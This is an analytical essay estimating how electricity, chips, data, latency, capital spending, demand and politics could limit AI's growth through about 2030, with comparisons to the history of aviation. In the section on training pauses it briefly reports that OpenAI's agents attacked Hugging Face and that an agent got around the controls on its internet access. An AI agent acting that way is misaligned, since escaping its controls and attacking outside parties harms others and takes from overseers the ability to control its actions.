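Epoch AI's 2024 study asked how large a training run each input would allow by 2030.

| Input | Largest possible run, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays in communication) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that electricity was likely to become the first constraint. Such a run is 5,000 times as large as Llama 3.1's, which needed 27 megawatts. The power would grow much less than the computing, because the study expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to save another factor of 2, and runs to last 3 times as long:

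27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 megawatts

That is nearly 6 gigawatts (GW). A year later Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies, forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW.

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. If the trends continued, the largest system in June 2030 would need 9,000 megawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest site in November 2026, a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and the AI company Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts. It had overtaken xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimates count only the computing hardware and are usually within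 a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

If the largest site keeps doubling its power every year, its power t years after November 2026 is

P = 1.04 × 2^t gigawatts

This gives 16.6 GW in November 2030, or about 20 GW with cooling and other overheads. American power stations produced 477 GW on average in 2023, so one site would use about 4 percent of the nation's electricity. It would need the full output of three dams the size of Grand Coulee, the country's largest power station. After another four and a half years of doubling, a single site would use the entire national output.

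The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, short of the roughly 2,900 that the doubling trend calls for. Epoch AI leaves out projects that have not broken ground, but a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a much larger one for early 2028 would probably be visible by now. On present plans, the power of the largest site will grow by roughly 70 percent a year, which is still very fast, and developers can also spread a training run over several sites.

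The United States has enough generation for AI's next few years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW in late 2025, and between 2000 and 2010 American companies added an average of 25 GW of net gas-fired capacity a year. Connecting a site to the grid is harder. In 2024 a new power plant typically waited five years for a connection, a transmission line took about ten years, and a large transformer could take two. Developers respond by requesting connections in several places at once. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview with a chip-industry analyst, puts the requests at roughly 1,000 GW, twice what the country uses. Most of that can't be real demand, but the extra requests lengthen the queue for everyone.

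Writers who seem to disagree about electricity often describe the same situation. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the most acute constraint on American computing and measures it by how quickly a site can get power. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the country has the electricity but can't get it to the data centres. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

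The main reason to side with Epoch AI is that paying more for power costs less than leaving chips idle. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at about $30 billion, including $20 billion for chips, and a gas plant to run it at about $3.5 billion. Doubling the price of the plant would raise the total by only about a tenth. A year's delay would cost more, because the performance of AI chips per dollar has lately been rising by 49 percent a year. Chips bought for $20 billion and left idle for a year could be replaced at the end of it for $13.4 billion, a loss of $6.6 billion, or nearly twice the cost of the gas plant.

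This explains why companies build their own supply instead of waiting for the grid. SemiAnalysis, the analyst's firm, counted at least 12 manufacturers that had each sold more than 400 megawatts of gas equipment for American data centres. Google bought Intersect, which builds solar farms and storage beside data centres, according to Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*. IFP, a Washington think tank, considers on-site generation the most practical way to power 5-gigawatt sites. But gas plants need pipelines, and Epoch AI thought in its study that supplying more than about 100 gigawatts would take an unprecedented effort.

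Each additional gigawatt of electricity in the same place takes somewhat longer to obtain and costs somewhat more, but there is no threshold like the rise in drag that aircraft meet near Mach 1. For now, AI companies can accept the delay and pay the extra cost.

Forecasts of an electricity shortage have also been wrong before. Lovins (2025), whose own forecast of American energy use in 2000 was close to right, recalls that in 1999 the coal industry expected information technology to need half the nation's electricity by 2020, but it used only a few percent. He thinks today's boom could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of surplus data centres and power plants, partly because AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples every year. But AI's electricity use has kept growing. OpenAI's data centres went from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while its computing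 power rose about 17-fold.

### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year after that. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Even so, manufacturers are far ahead of the pace Epoch AI thought necessary in 2024. Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents, and that the world would need around 100 million for one company to get that many. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027.

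The leading developers have been growing even faster, by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, their share after t years is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

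That share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80 percent in five. It can't exceed 100 percent, so by about 2031 at the latest these companies would have to slow to the chip industry's growth rate. They would have to slow earlier if Google, Meta and others also want more. This is one of the few limits on AI whose date can be calculated, although the date depends on growth rates that Epoch AI considers too recent to be stable.

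Production of AI chips can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest inputs. In 2024 these were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, was planning to expand its packaging capacity by 60 percent a year. Memory makers were meeting demand largely by converting factories that had made ordinary memory.

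An older hardware study by Epoch AI found that the memory on each chip was doubling only every four years, while its computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. Some of a processor's speed is wasted when it has to wait for data. But the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown by 4.1 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so memory has been no worse a bottleneck than the processors. The supply of chips can also jump. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of Google's AI chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

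Chip supply may reach a threshold later. In 2024 data-centre chips used only a small part of TSMC's most advanced production, so Nvidia could get more by outbidding makers of phone chips. Epoch AI estimated that giving all of that production to AI would allow roughly ten times as much computing by 2030. After that, growth would depend on new factories, and TSMC's total capacity had been growing by only 8 percent a year. Costs would not rise as abruptly as drag does near the speed of sound, because TSMC can anticipate demand and build early. In 2026 the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent, a modest sign of scarcity.

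### How far chips are from the laws of physics

By the rough measure of energy per transistor per cycle, Intel's 1971 microprocessor was a hundred billion times above Landauer's minimum, and today's chips are much closer to it. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and uses 700 watts at about 1.7 billion cycles a second. That is 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per transistor per cycle, about 1,700 times the minimum.

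The true gap is wider, because most transistors don't switch in a given cycle. If one in ten does, each switch uses about 17,000 times the minimum energy. But a transistor needs perhaps a hundred times the minimum to switch reliably. If both guesses are right, energy efficiency could improve about 170 times, or a little over seven doublings. The energy efficiency of AI chips has been doubling every three years, so at that rate the improvement would take about two decades.

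Other limits may come sooner. The processors use only about 40 percent of the electricity in an AI data centre, and if they used none, the same supply could run only 1.7 times as many. Some recent speed gains came from using shorter numbers. A chip can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and developers are already moving to 4 bits. Even if a model could work with 1-bit numbers, only two more halvings would remain.

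Chip makers got around the clock-speed plateau by running more processors in parallel, which suits AI training unusually well. But each additional chip costs money to buy and power, so spending replaces clock speed as the limit on computing power.

### The stock of human text

A larger model needs more text as well as more computing. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the size of a model in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A rule of thumb named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, so

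training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The amount of text needed therefore grows with the square root of training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text must grow about 2.2-fold a year.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, after removing duplicates, and expected it to grow by only half by 2030. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion. If training sets grew 2.2 times larger each year, developers would use up the whole web a little over four years later, around the end of 2028, in a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The uncertainty is large, since the stock could be 100 trillion tokens if only existing collections count, or 3,000 trillion if private data is included.

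Nesov expects the shortage of training text to start in 2027. The largest models are now "sparse", meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This saves computation, but by his estimate a very sparse model should be trained on 240 tokens for each parameter it uses, rather than 20. He guesses that a leading model in 2028 will have less than a quarter of the text it could use, and one in 2031 about a fifteenth.

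The simplest remedy is to reuse the same text. Nesov thinks four or five passes are plausible. If each pass were as useful as the first, four passes over 500 trillion tokens would support a training run of 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A model learns less from later passes, so the real gain would be smaller. Epoch AI thought images, audio and video might triple the available data, and that models could also write text for other models to learn from.

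Reinforcement learning avoids the problem in another way. The model attempts tasks with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The supply of human text no longer matters much, but someone has to design the tasks. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, argues that this kind of training may mostly bring out abilities the model gained in pre-training. GPT-5 is evidence against the strongest version of that view, because it outperformed the larger GPT-4.5 at coding and search. It is much less certain whether the method works as well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

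Data has no sharp threshold either. A developer who runs short gets less from each additional FLOP, and the loss grows gradually.

### Latency and the speed of light

Training proceeds in steps. In each one the chips process a batch of tokens, work out how to adjust the parameters and share the results before they start the next batch. More chips can process a larger batch, but they can't start a step before the last one has finished:

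shortest possible run = number of steps × shortest time per step

If a training run were spread over data centres across the United States, linked by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, light would take about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop. Each training step needs two trips, so the data centres could complete at most 240 million steps in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model could train on 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. This is more than 100,000 times as large as Grok 4's run, so distance alone won't stop developers from combining several sites.

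Delays inside a single site may matter sooner. To finish a larger model in the same time, a developer has to divide each training step among more chips, and eventually the chips spend more time exchanging data than calculating. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimates that this starts to hold back runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a "latency wall" makes runs above 2 × 10³¹ FLOP impossible with existing methods. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from Nesov's guess for 2026, they would reach the first figure in early 2028 and the second around 2032.

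Of all the limits on AI's inputs, this one most resembles the drag rise near Mach 1. It has a physical cause, engineers can estimate where it begins, and beyond that point each additional chip contributes less. Swept wings postponed the drag rise, and the most promising way to postpone this limit is to use larger batches, which reduces the number of steps. Above a certain batch size, the model learns less per token, but nobody knows exactly what that size is for models a hundred times larger than today's.

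### Better algorithms

Developers also find ways to get the same performance from less computing. Researchers combine the two kinds of progress in a single figure:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, with a plausible range of 2 to 6 times. The table shows the resulting yearly growth in effective compute. The last row assumes that only the speed of each chip still improves.

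| Growth of training compute | Efficiency × 2 | Efficiency × 3 | Efficiency × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 5 | × 10 | × 15 | × 30 |
| × 2.5 | × 5 | × 7.5 | × 15 |
| × 1.4 | × 2.8 | × 4.2 | × 8.4 |

On the middle estimate, effective compute would quadruple every year even if developers stopped adding chips and lengthening runs. Uncertainty about algorithms matters as much as uncertainty about hardware, because halving the annual growth factor of training compute has the same effect as efficiency tripling each year instead of growing sixfold.

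Progress in algorithms is also uneven. The reasoning techniques of 2024 cut the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold, a gain that would ordinarily take two years. That figure is rough and varies between tests. Developers can't count on another such discovery arriving on schedule, any more than Stine could count on a new principle of propulsion.

Algorithms could keep AI advancing through a hardware slowdown only if researchers can keep improving them without more hardware. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of this kind of spending goes to experiments rather than the final training run. If the supply of chips stopped growing, experiments would compete with paying users for chips, and algorithmic progress would probably slow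 too. Past data can't show by how much, because algorithms and hardware have improved together the whole time.

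## Money, demand and political decisions as limits on AI's growth

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta put about $410 billion into capital expenditure (capex) in 2025 and plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, which for these four companies now means mostly data centres and chips. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a technology investor's quarterly count.

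| Year | Capex, billions of dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250 | 0.9% |
| 2025 | 410 | 1.3% |
| 2026, planned | 720–740 | 2.3% |
| 2027, if it reaches a trillion | 1,000 | 3.0% |

The shares assume a US gross domestic product of about $32 trillion in 2026, growing by 5 percent a year in current dollars. They are rough because the figures include spending abroad and about a third of Amazon's capex goes outside its cloud business, to warehouses for example. But the figures also leave out other large spenders, including Oracle and SpaceX.

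None of the four has given a number for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, which would be 37 percent growth, about half the 2026 rate. S&P expects a wider group of six American companies, including SpaceX, to spend more than $1.3 trillion (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). The research firm TrendForce expects nine companies, four of them Chinese, to spend more than $1.5 trillion, a rise of 60 percent after 106 percent in 2026 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

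How long could such growth last? If capex grows at a yearly rate g and GDP at 5 percent, the four companies' share of GDP t years after 2026 is

share = 2.3% × ((1 + g) ÷ 1.05)^t

The table gives the number of years until the share reaches each of three levels. British railway companies invested about 7 percent of national income in 1847, at the height of the railway mania. American businesses together invest about 14 percent of GDP in buildings, equipment and software.

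| Yearly growth of capex | 7% of GDP | 14% of GDP | 100% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% (2026) | 2.1 years | 3.4 years | 7 years |
| 60% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 9 years |
| 37% (a trillion in 2027) | 4.2 years | 6.8 years | 14 years |

If four companies kept increasing their investment at the 2026 rate, by about 2030 they would be investing as much as all American businesses do now. Growth therefore has to slow well before then, and the forecasts for 2027 suggest that the slowdown is about to begin.

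NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at about 0.7 percent of GDP. The four companies' spending passed that share in 2024 and will reach about three times NASA's peak share in 2026. But Apollo's peak was a political choice, so it is a poor guide to how much a country can spend. The railway companies reached ten times NASA's share because investors expected to earn the money back. Railway investment collapsed when many of the lines earned less than investors expected.

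### Who pays for AI

Congress alone funded Apollo, and two governments paid to develop Concorde. AI companies get money from investors, from customers who pay to use AI, and from the profits of older businesses such as search advertising, so no single vote could cut off all of it.

The four companies have paid for most of their data centres so far with cash from their older businesses, and little of that cash is now left over. They put 64 percent of their operating cash into capex in the first nine months of 2025. In the same months of 2026 they put in almost all of it, $496.7 billion out of $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish financial report. Their capex had grown by 93 percent and their operating cash by 24 percent.

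If operating cash grows by another 24 percent, the four will have roughly

498 × (4 ÷ 3) × 1.24 ≈ 823 billion dollars

in 2027. A trillion dollars of capex would leave them about $180 billion short, even if they paid no dividends. Bank of America's estimate is similar, a shortfall of about $163 billion on capex of up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

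The large cloud companies can probably borrow that much. Moody's thinks most of them can take on more debt, but warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow their spending, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). But growth in their capital spending now depends on lenders and shareholders in a way it didn't in 2025.

Shareholders have become nervous. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during the third quarter. The previous quarter was the first time it had done so in 22 years as a public company, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting their results in late October, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.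 Yet on 18 November investors paid $81.3 billion, more than three times NASA's yearly budget, for shares in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in the largest initial public offering on record.

AI's many backers depend on one another. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). When Anthropic listed, it also raised $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Anthropic will spend some of that money on chips and computing from these companies. If its sales fell, they would lose both as investors and as suppliers.

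Long contracts may keep the spending going after demand weakens. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity and cannot cancel 70 percent of it, or $441 billion, which is six and a half years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic is closer to the position of the electricity companies that ordered reactors in the early 1970s than to that of the airlines, which could drop their Concorde options at little cost. Capital spending could therefore be a late indicator of trouble, as Apollo's flights were. Its crews kept flying farther for three years after NASA's budget began to fall.

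### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic took in more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and lost far less money.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Share of operating costs that revenue covered | 97% | 48% |
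| Where the figures come from | company filing, unaudited | unnamed sources |

OpenAI's revenue figure comes from a person familiar with a presentation to investors, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its loss figure comes from the same kind of source, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic published its figures in its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Companies don't normally have interim figures like these audited. The two companies count revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so the gap between their revenues is uncertain.

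Annualised revenue, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, is even less reliable. In September, unnamed sources put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026), a brief item on a little-known news site, reported that OpenAI's figure was later about $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that annualised revenue had not grown for two months and that quarterly results were running almost 20 percent below OpenAI's projections.

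Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Its quarterly growth slowed from more than 140 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Growth will have to slow much further, because at 47 percent a quarter Anthropic's revenue would equal US GDP in about four years.

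Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its spending on computing. For every dollar it spent on computing, it took in less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI still needs investors to fund about half of its spending.

It is harder to judge whether the cloud companies will earn back their capital spending. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39 percent to $46 billion, Microsoft's Azure revenue grew by 48 percent to $33.2 billion (Love and Soper, 2026, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*), and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Their combined quarterly revenue was at least $39 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $156 billion at a yearly rate. Some of the increase came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some had little to do with AI.

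Servers last for years, so the fair comparison is with the value they lose each year. Alphabet puts about 65 percent of its technical spending into servers and networking, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into buildings. If the other companies do the same and the buildings last 20 years, $730 billion of new assets lose

730 × (0.65 ÷ 6 + 0.35 ÷ 20) ≈ 92 billion dollars

of value a year. The extra $156 billion of cloud revenue would cover that and leave $64 billion for electricity, staff and profit. If the chips are worth replacing after only three years, the yearly loss rises to about $171 billion, and the extra revenue doesn't even pay for the hardware. So the case for the whole build-out depends heavily on how soon newer chips make the present ones worthless. The calculation is harsh in one respect, since many of the data centres the companies paid for in 2026 have yet to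 open.

### Are users getting enough?

California's officials predicted the end of growth in air conditioning by counting homes that already had it. The same approach works for AI if its total use is

number of users × tasks per user × computing per task

The number of people using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is beginning to look like the upper half of an S-curve. PYMNTS reports that it has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, which implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI had reported 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October, so the number doubled in eight months and then took about a year to grow by half. Further growth is limited because only about six billion people use the internet, and China blocks ChatGPT.

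Businesses are at an earlier stage. In the Census Bureau's survey of American firms, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent over eight months in 2025–26, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. An S-curve through those two points with a ceiling of 100 percent reaches 50 percent in early 2030 and 90 percent around the end of 2035. But two points can't establish the ceiling, and some small firms, such as a plumber with three employees, may never need much AI. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that uses it all day.

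Companies' reports of their returns are less encouraging. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Returns may still come, since earlier technologies also spread for years before they raised profits. For now, though, many customers are paying for AI in the hope of returns and could stop.

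There is no obvious ceiling on how many tasks each user gives AI or how much computing each task uses. A household has little use for a second air conditioner, but a company can give an AI agent work that would take a programmer all day, and then start a hundred more agents. Anthropic had 950 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year in September 2025 and 11,900 a year later. This demand is far from saturation, although much of it comes from programming, and demand from other kinds of work may not grow the same way.

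### Cheap models and frontier models

AI of a given quality quickly becomes cheaper to use. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or by a factor of about 19 a year. But the best models cost more to train each year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4 times a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, the cost grows 3.7 times a year.

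This could lead to a stall like the one in airliner speed. Suppose most customers want AI for letters, summaries and simple programming. Once a cheap model does these well enough, they would have little reason to pay for a better one, just as most passengers had little reason to pay for Concorde when a 747 would get them there. Developers would then struggle to recover the cost of the next large training run, even if AI use kept spreading. Models would become cheaper and more common, as air travel did after 1958, without becoming much more capable.

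The usual reply is that cheaper AI creates new uses, as cheaper chips did. It depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the quantity sold is proportional to price^(−ε), where ε is the elasticity, revenue is proportional to

price^(1 − ε)

Halving the price raises revenue by 41 percent if the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, and cuts it by 29 percent if the elasticity is 0.5. OpenAI cut its prices sharply in 2026, and its revenue rose by almost half in one quarter. That suggests an elasticity well above 1, but OpenAI released better models at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the growth came from the price cuts.

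This reply also doesn't show that anyone will pay for frontier models, because total spending on AI might keep growing while the extra demand goes entirely to cheap models. Demand for frontier models depends on how many customers have tasks that cheaper models fail at. At present there are plenty of these customers. Anthropic sells some of the most expensive models on the market, and in 2026 it overtook a competitor that was cutting prices.

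By a rough calculation, the premium a new model has to earn can be small. If a training run costs $1 billion and the model stays ahead of cheaper ones for six months, recovering that cost takes about $170 million a month more than its predecessor would have earned, after the cost of running the model. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $5.7 billion a month, so the premium would be 3 percent of revenue. If training costs grow 3.7 times a year while revenue only doubles, the premium rises to about 10 percent after two years and about 35 percent after four. Developers also have to recover the cost of their experiments. The "good enough" argument is therefore weak for the models of 2027 and stronger for those of 2030, unless revenue keeps growing almost as fast as costs.

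### Data-centre halts in Texas and elsewhere

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused new grid connections for very large users of electricity, and on 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. Both halts were to last until the grid operator, ERCOT, had audited the projects (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*, 2026). ERCOT had received requests to connect 474 gigawatts (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). Record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 gigawatts.

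The permit freeze lasted eight weeks, during which builders kept working on approved sites. The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and the first permit it then issued appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. But Abbott had lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate halt to new data centres until the legislature passes stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. She takes office on 19 January 2027.

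Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres the same day and chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Several Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A community in Kansas passed a ten-year ban on those that use large amounts of water, according to *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (The New Republic, 2026). Only about 266,000 people voted on local moratoriums, according to *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues), an article from a group that campaigns against the data-centre industry. More important for the industry, six new governors ran on moratoriums, according to the same article.

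Local bans on data centres are the political limit on AI that most resembles the ban on supersonic flight over land. In both cases people nearby put up with the nuisance while the benefits go mostly to others, and politicians respond to the neighbours. Noise is also one of the complaints about data centres. But a data centre can serve customers in Dallas from another state or country, while a supersonic airliner has to fly over the people who live along its route. A local ban therefore moves the building and adds to its cost. A national moratorium, or bans in most of the states with spare power, would slow construction much more. President Trump opposes such bans and says towns that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

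### Training pauses and the argument over a slowdown

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. In September, an agent got around the controls on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models until it had added safeguards. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks during the summer.

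These pauses were too short to affect the trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay puts a developer

5^(14 ÷ 365) ≈ 1.06

or about 6 percent behind, which would be invisible on a logarithmic chart. A pause of a year would leave it at a fifth of the level it would otherwise have reached. If growth then resumed at the old rate, the curve would have moved one year to the right. It might even catch up, because chip makers would probably have gone on delivering chips.

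Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a longer delay in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make AI safer. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should set a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

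A developer that slows down alone loses customers to the others. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic will not slow down by itself beyond admitting outside evaluators. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, Amodei promised more broadly that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise has not yet been tested, and a long pause would be very expensive because Anthropic now also has public shareholders and $441 billion of contracts it can't cancel.

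The US government could make a slowdown apply to everyone, but it opposes one. Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. A few days later, he and six technology companies signed a legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside audits.

The US government could shrink NASA's program simply by cutting its budget. It could not stop AI that way, because private companies pay for most of it. It would have to forbid large training runs, check that nobody was carrying them out in secret, and either persuade China to do the same or accept falling behind. The supersonic ban was easier to enforce because people under the flight path could hear a violation. A coordinated slowdown therefore looks unlikely under present policy, but policy can change quickly after a shock. Sputnik led the US to spend more on space,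 and Kennedy promised a Moon landing less than four years after the launch. A serious accident with AI could instead lead to less spending on AI.

### AI that helps to build AI

Aircraft are an imperfect comparison for AI because a better AI system can write code, design chips and run experiments for its successor, whereas a faster airliner did not help engineers design the next one. If this effect is strong enough, AI progress accelerates, and past growth rates are a poor guide to future ones.

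Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models may advance faster than its safety work because it uses AI in its own research, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Anthropic also says that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, although its own models did the rating. Even if that work took no time, Amdahl's law would limit the overall gain in speed to 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 35 percent, until AI could do the rest. Studies from outside the company found more modest results. When Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions, the agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the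 number of software releases by only 30 percent. Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and the companies that make chips and generate electricity can't expand as fast as software. Engineers have used computers to design better chips since the 1970s, which is a weaker form of the same feedback loop. It probably helped Moore's law to last, but it didn't shorten the doubling time.

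## Whether the end of a trend can be dated in advance

In September 2014 the programmer Maciej Cegłowski told a conference of web designers that computing was about to level off as aviation had. In the talk, Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), he imagined a Boeing engineer in 1965 predicting air travel fifty years ahead. Airliner speeds had risen from 170 kilometres per hour in the 1920s to nearly 1,000 in the late 1950s, so the engineer would have expected routine supersonic flights and bases on the Moon. He would least have expected the Boeing 787, which looks like the 707 and flies slightly slower.

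Cegłowski thought computing was running into physical and economic barriers that weren't worth crossing. Heat had stopped the rise in clock speeds around 2005, and each new generation of chips needed a more expensive factory. Ordinary devices had also become good enough that people happily swapped desktop computers for phones with weaker processors and less storage. He said Intel could probably build a 20-gigahertz processor, just as Boeing could build a Mach 3 airliner, but wouldn't. He overestimated Intel, since enthusiasts using liquid helium have reached only a little over 9 gigahertz. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014.

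He was largely right about consumer devices. Worldwide smartphone sales peaked at about 1.5 billion in 2016 and were around 1.25 billion in 2025, partly because people keep their phones longer. Apple's phone chips went from 2 billion transistors in 2014 to 19 billion in 2023, a doubling every 2.8 years, but most owners still use their phones for messages, photographs and browsing. The largest consumer hard drive held 8 terabytes when he spoke and about 30 in 2025, growth of only 13 percent a year. He was too gloomy about internet connections, which became several times faster.

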